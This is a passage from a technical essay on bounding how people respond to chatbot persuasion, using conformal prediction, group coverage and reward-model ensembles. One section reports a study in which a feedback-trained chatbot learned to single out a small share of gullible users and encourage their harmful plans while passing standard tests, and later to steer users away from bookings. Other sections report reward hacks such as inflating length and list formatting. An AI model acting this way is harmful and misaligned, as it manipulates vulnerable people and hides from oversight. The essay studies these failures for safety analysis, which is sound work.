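The chosen k also measures how much information a model provides about the population. Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call centre with a fixed number of real people, where repeated calls reveal what those people think but nothing about anyone else. By this measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents on the opinion questions, the most of any model tested, while every model was worth about 20 or fewer on the mathematics questions. A real poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage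 points on an evenly split question. Newer models may well be worth more respondents.

These bounds apply to the population average, not to any individual's answer. If half of all readers rate the insomnia claim 20 and the other half rate it 80, the average is 50, and an interval of 45 to 55 covers it but contains nobody's rating. With better data, the interval can shrink towards a point while people remain as different as before. The same method could bound the share of readers with ratings above 80, which is closer to what a safety team wants to know, but it would not identify those readers.

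### Synthetic respondents vary too little

A researcher could get an interval for one person's response by asking a digital twin the same question 100 times and taking the range that holds the middle 90 answers. This would work only if the simulated answers varied as much as real ones.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested this with the European Social Survey. They described 14,000 respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, by 31 attributes such as age, health and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person. Suchecki and Florès used the same kind of regression to predict the real and the simulated answers from the attributes.

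The profile explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, compared with 70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. As a fraction of the total variance of human answers to a question, the unexplained variance was 0.81 for people, 0.26 for Gemini and 0.15 for GPT-5-mini.

An interval for a single recorded answer has to cover the measurement error in that answer. This error makes people's answers look less predictable than their attitudes really are, but Suchecki and Florès calculate that, for a typical question, it would have to account for more than three quarters of the variation in human answers to close the gap with GPT-5-mini.

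Asking the model again doesn't restore the missing variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 profiles, the variance between repeats was 0.098, or 12% of the unexplained human variance.

Intervals taken from this spread will be too narrow, and we can estimate roughly how much from the variances. Suppose human ratings on the belief scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the errors are bell-shaped, and the simulator's intervals are correctly centred for each profile.

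| Where the 90% interval comes from | Margin | Real answers covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, same profile asked repeatedly | ±13 points | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini, variation the profile leaves unexplained | ±16 points | 52% |
| Gemini, variation the profile leaves unexplained | ±21 points | 64% |
| Real people, variation the profile leaves unexplained | ±37 points | 90% |

Actual coverage would probably be lower, because GPT-5-mini's average simulated answer also differed from the human average by 0.5 standard deviations on a typical question. A shift of that size lowers the 43% to about 38%.

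Calibrating the intervals on real people's answers to the question of interest solves the problem. Multiplying every interval by a fixed factor would not, because the right factor depends on the question. The variance between GPT-5-mini's repeats was 4.5% of the unexplained human variance for life satisfaction and 31.5% for loyalty to leaders. Newer models might vary more realistically, but this can only be checked against human answers.

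### Reported and held belief

Classical test theory, a standard account of measurement in psychology, models a recorded answer as X = T + E, where T is the true score and E is random error. Despite its name, the true score may differ from what the person believes, because it is the average of the answers they would give if asked infinitely many times.

Suppose a reader is privately 85% sure that the herbal pill works but always reports about 60, because a higher number would make them look gullible. Asking repeatedly gives an accurate estimate of the reported rating, 60. A conformal interval of 40 to 80 covers the reader's ratings but not their belief, and the calibration data don't show this. A chatbot's message could also change what people are willing to report without changing what they believe, or change their beliefs without changing their reports.

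Covering the held belief requires an extra assumption. If the reported and held beliefs never differ by more than d points, then widening a 90% interval for the reported belief by d at each end covers the held belief with at least 90% probability. For this reader, d would have to be at least 25, which widens the interval from 40–80 to 15–100, since the scale stops at 100.

The ratings carry no information about d. A researcher could look for d in behaviour, such as whether the reader buys the pill, but people also buy remedies they doubt, and a purchase is just another recorded response. No statistical method can cover a belief that nobody has measured, so a bound calibrated on ratings supports claims only about ratings.

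## Coverage for individuals and vulnerable groups

A team that calibrates on the right kind of response still has to check whose responses the intervals cover. Suppose 2% of readers are vulnerable to the herbal pill message, perhaps because they believe whatever a chatbot tells them. The intervals could miss all of these readers and cover 91.8% of everyone else. Marginal coverage would then be 0.98 × 91.8%, or about 90%, which is the guaranteed level. Among a million users, the intervals would miss the ratings of all 20,000 vulnerable people.

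A group can't have more misses than the whole population, so a group with population share π has a miss rate of at most α/π. With α = 0.1, this limit is 20% for a group that makes up half the population. For a group of 10% or less, the limit is 100%, so marginal coverage gives no guarantee for that group.

### Uneven coverage in practice

In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) measured coverage by group for predicted survey answers. They used 4,591 members of a Pew panel, who had rated the expected impact of AI on a five-level scale, and split them into 12 groups by race and education. Their best predictor, a set of decision trees, covered 90.5% of people overall. Averaged over 100 random splits, its coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian or other" category with some college education.

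Rafe and Das emphasise a larger figure, the average gap of 13.5 percentage points between the best-covered and worst-covered groups within a single split. Much of that gap is probably sampling noise, because the smallest groups had only about 30 test people in each split. The 5.6-point range in the groups' averages seems a better estimate of the real difference.

Coverage can be more uneven when the groups differ in risk. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of brain and memory measurements in two Alzheimer's research cohorts of 400 and 658 patients. With the same margin for everyone, coverage for patients at high clinical risk was on average 6.1 percentage points below target. High-risk demographic groups, such as people over 80, had no shortfall on average, although some individual groups did. Among patients with the most severe impairment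 in the smaller cohort, a 90% target gave 82.5% coverage, but this figure is based on only 40 visits.

The forecasts for these patients have more large errors, so a margin set by the whole population is too narrow for them. Recruiting more people from the same population would make the estimate of that margin more precise but would not widen it. A similar problem seems likely for persuasion, since a network trained mostly on other people will probably predict the responses of unusually persuadable people badly.

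### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every individual

Conditional coverage would rule out such gaps. It requires

P( Y lies in the interval | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every x, where x is one particular person reading one particular message. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can achieve this for every possible population and still give useful intervals. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result: if no single description has a positive probability of recurring, the intervals must have infinite average length. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same reasoning gives an average width of at least 90 points when α = 0.1.

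To see why, imagine one reader in two populations. In the first, people like this reader usually rate the insomnia claim about 30. The second is identical, except that everyone whose description is extremely close to this reader's rates it 100. If such people make up one in a million, a calibration set of 99 people has a 99.99% chance of containing none of them. The data then look the same in both populations, so the method produces the same interval.

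In the second population, that interval has to contain 100 at least 90% of the time, so it must also contain 100 almost 90% of the time in the first population, where nobody like this reader gives that rating. As the set of similar people shrinks, "almost 90%" becomes "at least 90%". The same argument applies to every other rating, so each possible rating must be in the interval at least 90% of the time. The procedure described earlier, which ignores the data and outputs the whole scale 90% of the time, already achieves this. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same kind of limit by treating prediction intervals as statistical tests.

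The proof depends on descriptions being nearly unique. If a network received only each person's sex and age band, many people would share each description, and a team could calibrate for each one. But a digital twin built from a two-hour interview uses a transcript that no one else shares. The detail that might help a network predict an individual therefore also makes it impossible to check coverage for that individual from one response.

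*Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) notes that a team can also get around the result by assuming that responses change smoothly from one description to the next. Data from similar people then provide information about the person in question. Barber and colleagues point out that existing methods of this kind reach conditional coverage only as the sample grows without limit. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for messages, since adding the three words "your doctor agrees" to the herbal pill message might change the response a lot.

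### Coverage for every group above a minimum size

A weaker goal is to cover every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the groups. Barber and colleagues show that a team can do this by running ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter marginal target, 1 − αδ. For any group G with a share of at least δ,

αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and in G) = P(G) × P(miss | G) ≥ δ × P(miss | G).

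Dividing by δ shows that the miss rate in G is at most α.

A marginal coverage target of 99.8% (1 − 0.1 × 0.02) ensures at least 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 2% of the population. At that target, the calibration set needs at least 499 people before the interval can be narrower than the whole scale.

The table shows how quickly the margin grows. It assumes bell-shaped errors that average 25 points, about the same as those of Peng and colleagues' twins.

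| Smallest group covered | Marginal target | Minimum calibration set | Margin on the belief scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population only | 90% | 9 people | ±52 points |
| 10% of people | 99% | 99 people | ±81 points |
| 2% of people | 99.8% | 499 people | ±97 points |
| 1% of people | 99.9% | 999 people | ±103 points |

With a margin of 97 points, every reader's interval includes ratings above 80, even if the network predicts a rating of 0. The margin would have to be 50 points for a reader with a predicted rating of 30 to get an interval that ends at 80. That would require an average error of about 13 points, roughly half the twins' error.

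Barber and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it must work for every population and every group of that size. Write L(c) for the shortest average length that achieves marginal coverage c when the population is fully known. Any method that meets the goal has an average length of at least the smallest value of

(1 − α)/(1 − sα) × L(1 − sαδ)

as s ranges from 0 to 1. Setting s to 1 gives L(1 − αδ), the length that the stricter marginal target needs. Smaller values of s correspond to giving some people an empty interval at random and everyone else a wider one. For bell-shaped errors, this trick shortens the average interval by less than 1%.

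The stricter target is hard to improve on because a group can be any list of descriptions. If each person's description is unique, one such list contains only the 2% of people whose responses are furthest from their predictions. The guarantee has to cover 90% of those people as well, so it can miss only a tenth of them, or 0.2% of the population.

### Calibrating each group separately

The team can get useful intervals again if it specifies the groups in advance. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, sorts the errors within each group and gives each group its own margin. The groups can't overlap, and the team has to know each new user's group.

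The nine-person minimum for a 90% target now applies to each group, but nine people are too few for a dependable margin because the group's long-run coverage would have a 13% chance of being below 80%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns about this problem. Marques gives 128 people as the number needed for coverage reliably within five points of the target. A random sample would need about 6,400 people to include that many from a group with a 2% share, so recruiting directly from the group would be cheaper.

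Rafe and Das conclude that separate calibration is not a dependable remedy for unfairness. It widened the average gap between groups from 13.5 to 14.7 points and slightly enlarged the average prediction set, from 3.24 to 3.28 of the five possible answers. But for Black college graduates, the worst-covered group, it raised coverage from 86.7% to 92.5% while adding an average of 0.44 answers per set. This seems a success for a safety claim, where the aim is to keep every group above 90% and overcoverage elsewhere only makes some sets larger than necessary.

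Calibrating each group separately fails when a group is too small for the target coverage and the team won't accept an interval spanning the whole scale. Zhong and colleagues used the group's largest observed error instead, because an unlimited interval is useless to a doctor. An interval based on the largest error among n people has coverage of only n/(n + 1), or two thirds for a group of two. In their smaller cohort, patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant had 58% coverage against a target of 95%.

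Their correction pools errors from several rounds of training and testing to give each group more calibration cases, and it keeps each group's margin at least as wide as the population's. It raised coverage for these patients to 93%, with intervals about 1.6 times as wide as those from the population margin.

### Groups that overlap

A reader can be over 65, live alone and sleep badly, and so belong to three groups at once. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles this by making the margin a sum, with one amount for each group the person belongs to. The method chooses the amounts by quantile regression, with the same lopsided penalty as conformalized quantile regression, so that the miss rate in every group comes close to the target. The calculation includes the new person and is repeated for each rating they might give, so that the new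 case is treated the same way as the calibration cases.

For a list of m groups, coverage in each group G satisfies

The probability that Y lies in the interval, given that X is in group G, is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) P(G)).

The lower limit on coverage holds for any number of calibration people, but with too few, the intervals may be much wider than necessary. Suppose a team names 20 groups and the smallest has a 2% share. With about 10,000 calibration people, the upper limit for that group is 100%, so its intervals could be wide enough to cover every response. Limiting the excess coverage to one percentage point takes about 100,000 people, including 2,000 from the small group.

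Group membership can be a matter of degree. For example, a team can use a loneliness score between 0 and 1 and obtain 90% coverage when each person is weighted by their score. For very flexible families of weighting functions, the method of Gibbs and colleagues no longer guarantees 90% coverage, but it estimates the actual coverage. In every case, the team chooses the functions before seeing the calibration responses.

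Barber and colleagues show how much data it takes to provide coverage among "people similar to this one" for every person. If each person is described by 500 numbers, and similar people are those within some distance of a given point, then a method calibrated on 249 people or fewer can do no better than the stricter marginal target. With that many numbers, groups defined by distance are so varied that they can pick out almost any subset of a small sample.

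### Groups defined partly by the response

For a safety claim, the most relevant group may be the readers who give a rating above 80. Nobody can identify them in advance, because membership depends on the response itself. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the method to such groups. It uses the margin for people who rate above 80 to decide whether to include a rating of 90, and the margin for everyone else to decide whether to include a rating of 40.

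Suppose 50 of 1,000 readers end up with ratings above 80, and 20 of those 50 are vulnerable. Coverage of 90% within the 50 allows five misses, so at least 15 of the 20 vulnerable readers are covered. A marginal guarantee would have allowed all 20 to be missed. At least 45 of the 50 have an interval that includes a rating above 80, so the team is warned about them. But if the network can't tell in advance who will be convinced, the team will get the same warning about roughly 90% of all readers.

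The method also handles characteristics that the system doesn't observe, such as whether a reader depends heavily on chatbots. The team supplies a probability that the reader does, based on the reader's description and response. To estimate these probabilities, the team still needs to measure dependence in some people.

Bairaktari and colleagues tested this on a network that detects toxic online comments. They defined 16 overlapping groups by the demographic attributes a comment mentions and whether it was toxic, and hid the attributes at test time. Their method had the most accurate coverage of the methods tested once the calibration set averaged more than 500 comments per group. With 250 per group, calibrating separately for toxic and non-toxic comments gave more accurate coverage. The best-calibrated groups had more than 2,000 comments each.

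The mathematical guarantee requires much more data than the experiment suggests. It limits the coverage error for a particular calibration set, at a chosen confidence level. With 100,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, the limit for a group with a 2% share is more than 42 percentage points. A slower version, which refits the margins for every new case, guarantees average coverage with an error limit like that of Gibbs and colleagues.

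### Limiting how unevenly the misses fall

Another approach treats each person's miss rate as a quantity that varies across the population. Marginal coverage limits only its average. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose limiting the average of a power of it. With the second power, the requirement is

average of (miss rate)² ≤ α².

Squaring gives more weight to people with high miss rates. If 2% of people had no coverage, they would contribute 0.02 to the average squared miss rate, which is more than the 0.01 allowed when α = 0.1. Under this limit, the worst-covered 2% could have an average miss rate of at most 71%, and at most a quarter of people could have a miss rate of 20% or more.

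Estimating a person's squared miss rate requires two responses from that person. If the responses are independent, the probability that the interval misses both is the square of the person's miss rate. When each person gives only one response, Lee and Ren replace the individual with a randomly chosen neighbourhood of similar people and check how often the interval misses two members of the same neighbourhood. The team has to specify in advance what counts as similar, how large the neighbourhoods are and how to sample them.

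This also takes a lot of data. For neighbourhoods of equal size and α = 0.1, Lee and Ren's formula requires at least 100 pairs in which both people fall inside the chosen neighbourhood. If each neighbourhood contains 2% of the population, a random pair qualifies with probability 0.02², so the team needs about 250,000 pairs, or 500,000 people. Neighbourhoods of 10% reduce this to 20,000 people.

The protection also depends on vulnerable people having similar descriptions. If they are scattered evenly, they make up 2% of each neighbourhood, and every neighbourhood can have 90% coverage even if the interval misses every vulnerable person.

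### Vulnerability that nobody has recorded

A reader whose partner died last week may be unusually easy to persuade, but a profile written last year doesn't include the death. The team can't assign this reader to the recently bereaved group, and it can estimate the probability that the reader belongs there only if something else in the profile correlates with recent loss.

Vulnerability can also be temporary. Someone who has slept badly for three nights may trust the herbal pill message, then dismiss it a week later. People can therefore move in and out of the vulnerable group. To calibrate for that group, the team would have to measure each reader's state just before the message, both in the calibration study and in every later conversation.

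In other cases, the only sign that people are vulnerable is that a message convinced them. Grouping people by response puts them with everyone else who was convinced, but calibration then requires records of such responses. A team can ethically collect several hundred of these for a mild claim about a sleep remedy, but not for messages that might lead someone back to drinking.

### A chatbot that learned to target 2% of users

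Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot can learn to identify vulnerable users without its developers pointing them out. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, to get good ratings from simulated users. In the main experiment, these users described problems such as gambling, smoking, theft or violence to a chatbot therapist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote each user's background and opening message.

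A small share of the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful replies. Their profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described people who made their own decisions. A second copy of Llama simulated each user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot on these conversations, collected new ones with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

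Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, two users who differed only in their character traits received opposite kinds of reply. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were gameable, removed the obvious clues to which ones were. In one, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit this faster than it had learned to exploit gullibility. In another, both kinds of user had identical profiles and opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

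The study shows that ordinary training on feedback can produce such targeting without anyone intending it, even in a model that isn't large. It doesn't establish how often this happens in deployed chatbots, because its users were simulated and may have rewarded harmful replies more consistently than real people would.

Targeting undermines a guarantee of average coverage because it concentrates unusual responses in a small group. Suppose a team calibrates on conversations with the trained chatbot, so that exchangeability holds. Most users get sensible advice and respond predictably, but the vulnerable 2% get encouragement and may respond in ways that the network rarely saw in training. If all of their responses fall outside the intervals, those misses are only a fifth of the 10% that the guarantee allows. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable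 users.

Defining groups by demographics would not help if the chatbot relies on something like favourite colour. The network's input includes both the person and the message, so the team could instead define groups by message, such as all replies that encourage a user's harmful plan. The team would then have to recognise the harmful messages, but would not need to know who is vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues had mixed results when they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. It was good at spotting open encouragement of harmful behaviour but often missed subtler steering. In a booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

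### When measuring vulnerability helps

Group guarantees can work well when a team has a good measure of vulnerability. For example, Zhong and colleagues could identify severely impaired patients because doctors had scored their impairment at the first visit. The repaired method raised coverage for this group from 82.5% to 90%, although the intervals had to be about twice as wide.

Measures of susceptibility to persuasion are likely to be less accurate. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 readers are vulnerable, and a questionnaire flags 2,800 readers, of whom 1,400 are vulnerable. Coverage of 90% in the flagged group allows 280 misses, all of which could be vulnerable readers. The other 600 vulnerable readers are unflagged, and the intervals could miss all of them because they make up less than 1% of the unflagged group. In the worst case, coverage among vulnerable readers is 1,120 out of 2,000, or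 56%.

That is much better than zero, but it depends on flagging few readers who aren't vulnerable. If a cautious team flags 20,000 readers to include all 2,000 vulnerable ones, 90% coverage in the flagged group allows 2,000 misses. Those could again be all the vulnerable readers, even though the questionnaire overlooked none of them.

Researchers have also developed methods that search the data for badly covered groups, so nobody has to name them. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that one such method becomes noisy when groups have few members. Another approach calibrates on people similar to the new case, but its randomness can give the same person different intervals on different runs. Small groups are a problem for any such search, because a calibration set of 1,000 people contains only about 20 members of a group that makes up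 2% of the population. An opponent who chooses cases after seeing the intervals would make the search even harder.

If the team can't measure vulnerability, it can still use the 99.8% marginal target. The proof for that target doesn't depend on how the group is defined, so it also applies to vulnerability that is unrecorded, temporary or visible only afterwards, as long as it affects at least 2% of cases. But with a predictor no more accurate than Peng and colleagues' twins, every reader's interval would include ratings above 80.

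## Uncertainty from ensembles

A team could use narrower intervals for most readers if it knew whose responses its network predicts badly. An ensemble is a common way to estimate this without collecting new human responses. It consists of several networks that do the same task but differ in, for example, their random starting weights or training data. If their predictions for a reader differ, some of them must be wrong, so the team has reason to be cautious. If they agree, they may still all be wrong in the same way.

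### Mean, spread and disagreement

Suppose K networks each predict the probability that a reader will rate the insomnia claim above 80. Call the predictions p₁, …, p_K. The ensemble's prediction is their mean,

p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_K) / K,

and its spread is their standard deviation,

u = √( [ (p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_K − p̄)² ] / (K − 1) ).

The same formulas work when the networks predict a rating instead of a probability.

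Researchers also use entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability leaves the outcome:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when the probability is 50%. The entropy of the ensemble's prediction splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_K) + disagreement.

The disagreement is zero only when all members make the same prediction. If two members both predict 50%, the total entropy (the entropy of their averaged prediction) is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, the total is still 1 bit, but the members' average entropy is 0.47 bits and the disagreement is 0.53 bits. Researchers often treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, because more data should show which member is right.

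### Five members that agree and are wrong

Suppose the five members of an ensemble predict a 62%, 63%, 64%, 65% and 66% chance that a reader's rating will be above 80, while the true probability is 90%. The mean prediction is 64% and the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. A range of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from 61% to 67%, far below the true value. For 1,000 such readers, the mean prediction implies 640 ratings above 80, but about 900 would occur.

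The entropy split is misleading here too. The real variation in people's responses is 0.47 bits, but the split gives about twice that, because disagreement between ensemble members makes up only 0.0006 of the total 0.943 bits.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls an error that all members share "invisible", because disagreement can't reveal it. In this example, the ensemble's error is 0.26 bits, about 400 times the disagreement. Adding more members of the same kind would only confirm the answer of 64%.

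An ensemble's spread has no coverage guarantee because it measures only how much the networks' predictions differ from one another. Conformal prediction instead uses the differences between a network's predictions and recorded human responses.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Reward models are the best-studied neural predictors of human judgment, so most of the evidence on ensembles comes from them. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

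P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A difference of 0.58 between two answers' scores gives a probability of 64%. Only the difference matters, so one member could score every answer ten points higher than another and still make identical predictions. The spread of their raw scores would then suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by penalizing scores that drift away from zero during training.

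An early test of such ensembles had a discouraging result, although the ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used people's choices between two summaries of the same text, mostly Reddit posts. They made copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned it on its own random half of the comparisons. Their main model had 417 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

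Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among ensemble members identified the wrong predictions. Individual human choices don't reveal the true probabilities, so they trained a separate reward model on all the data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and used it to generate the labels for training the ensemble. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members, which corresponds to only about 13% of the variation in error.

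An ensemble can be well calibrated even if disagreement among its members gives little warning of errors. Suppose it predicts a 64% chance that people will choose the summary it favors in each of 1,000 comparisons, and the true probability is 90% for half of the comparisons and 38% for the other half. People choose the favored summary 64% of the time overall, so the ensemble is calibrated. But every prediction is off by 26 percentage points, and the members may agree on all of them.

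Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to train on, but it did no better than choosing at random. They caution that they studied a single narrow task and suggest that ensembles with thousands of members might give good enough estimates. Developers still use ensembles for this purpose. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a reward model of about nine billion parameters with a small added ensemble, whose uncertainty helps select the answers that people compare. Selecting comparisons is less demanding than bounding an error, since a rough ranking by uncertainty could save labelling effort even if the ensemble's spread is much smaller than the error.

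### Errors from shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs relatively few human judgments because the network can stay close to what it has already learned, but this also keeps the members close to one another.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining a language model five times, with different random seeds, at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. For the largest size on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

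The differences appeared when the reward models were used to select text. Given 16 candidate summaries, two reward models with different pretraining chose different summaries as the best more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining with the one making the selection also rated its choices higher than other models did, so they were more likely to repeat its mistakes.

They then compared ensembles of five models by having each ensemble select the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model judged whether the selected summary was better than one produced without this selection.

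| Selector, largest size | Selected summary judged better |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members with different pretraining | 90% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may share some of the selectors' errors. A separately trained language-model judge also favored the ensembles with different pretraining on this task, but its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for answers from a helpful assistant.

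Pretraining the ensemble members differently didn't remove every error they shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to score well with these ensembles, they found five reward hacks, or ways to raise the score without improving the answer. The share of assistant answers in list format rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50%, both for the full ensemble and for three of its members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

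Subtracting the spread from the score would not stop this, because the spread is small when the members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push answers far from anything in the human data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their five pretrained models also shared an architecture and a source of text, which probably limited how much they could differ.

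Later work supports the view that pretraining shapes these errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favor different values. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much diversity shared training removes. They worked with predictions of the next piece of text rather than human judgments, and compared fully independent networks with networks that split off from a common ancestor partway through training. If b is the amount of shared training data and T the total, then

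share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Networks that share the first half of training lose about 63% of the spread. Extending the formula to networks that share the first 90% gives a loss of about 82%. Networks that share their main weights and train only small sets of added ones, a technique called LoRA, had a quarter to a half the spread of networks that split at the same point and trained all their weights.

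In the same work, results were more encouraging for large models. As models grew, the error shared by independent networks shrank faster than the spread between their predictions, so the spread accounted for a growing fraction of their reducible error. The size of this fraction depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is, and few teams can afford to pretrain several large models.

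### Comparing cheaper methods

Most teams use methods that require only one pretrained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, builds a reward ensemble from ten small output layers on the same two-billion-parameter model. The ensemble has only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. If the shared model discards a relevant fact about an answer, none of the ten layers can recover it.

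*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four such methods.

| Method | Source of the spread | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks that score the model's internal description of the answer | The whole language model |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of small added weights | The original weights |
| Dropout | 20 random choices of which internal signals to switch off | All the trained weights |
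| Bayesian linear head | A probability distribution over the weights of one output layer, from a Laplace approximation | The whole language model |

The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, though the LoRA and dropout tests used models of at most 4 billion. Each method gave a score and an uncertainty u, and the bounds were the score plus or minus a fixed multiple of u.

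In *RewardUQ*, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was typically below 0.10. The paper also measures how far the observed frequency exceeds the upper bound, averaged over groups of similar predictions. This error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on one 32-billion-parameter model.

A small bound error is limited evidence that the bounds are good, because very wide bounds would have no error and averaging within groups can hide errors about individual cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, bounds of 61% and 67% would have no error because they contain the overall frequency of 64%. But they would exclude the true probability for every comparison, which is either 90% or 38%.

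No method consistently scored best on a metric that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head was best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model unchanged improved considerably when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout. A better starting model helps, but every ensemble member inherits its errors.

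*RewardUQ* did not test any method inside a reinforcement learning loop, in which a chatbot trains against the reward model, so its results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates would have exposed hacks like those Eisenstein and colleagues found.

Disagreement can still help reveal errors that members don't share. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), each of three members predicts a mean and a variance for the score. The variance represents differences in human preferences, and the largest gap between members represents uncertainty in the models themselves. Training chatbots only on scores with low uncertainty worked better than training on all of them. Such a filter can be useful even if it catches only some errors, but a safety bound also has to account for the errors the filter misses.

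### More diverse ensembles

Using models from different companies should produce more diversity than changing a random seed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much. They asked language-model judges to choose the better of two answers and recorded when each judge was wrong. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is about

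n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Their main set had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses the same expression to show that the benefit of adding members levels off. With a correlation of 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

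The table gives results for 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

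The three strongest judges came from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Adding the small models roughly doubled the amount of independent information, but the majority vote of all 11 judges was less accurate than that of the best three. A team may therefore need one set of models for the most accurate prediction and a more varied set for estimating that prediction's uncertainty.

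Majority decisions can also be unreliable when the correlation between votes is low. When Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that one group of judges failed together, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while majority decisions became less reliable. Different kinds of system also share some errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized grading models and found that they tended to disagree with human raters in the same places.

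Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained ensemble members to disagree by penalizing agreement, but this increased the spread mainly by making each member less accurate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses eight reward models that represent different preferences, so that the split among them matches the split among human voters. If five of the eight score answer A above answer B, the ensemble predicts that about 62% of people prefer A. This disagreement describes variation between people, which is aleatoric, and gives little indication of whether the 62% is right.

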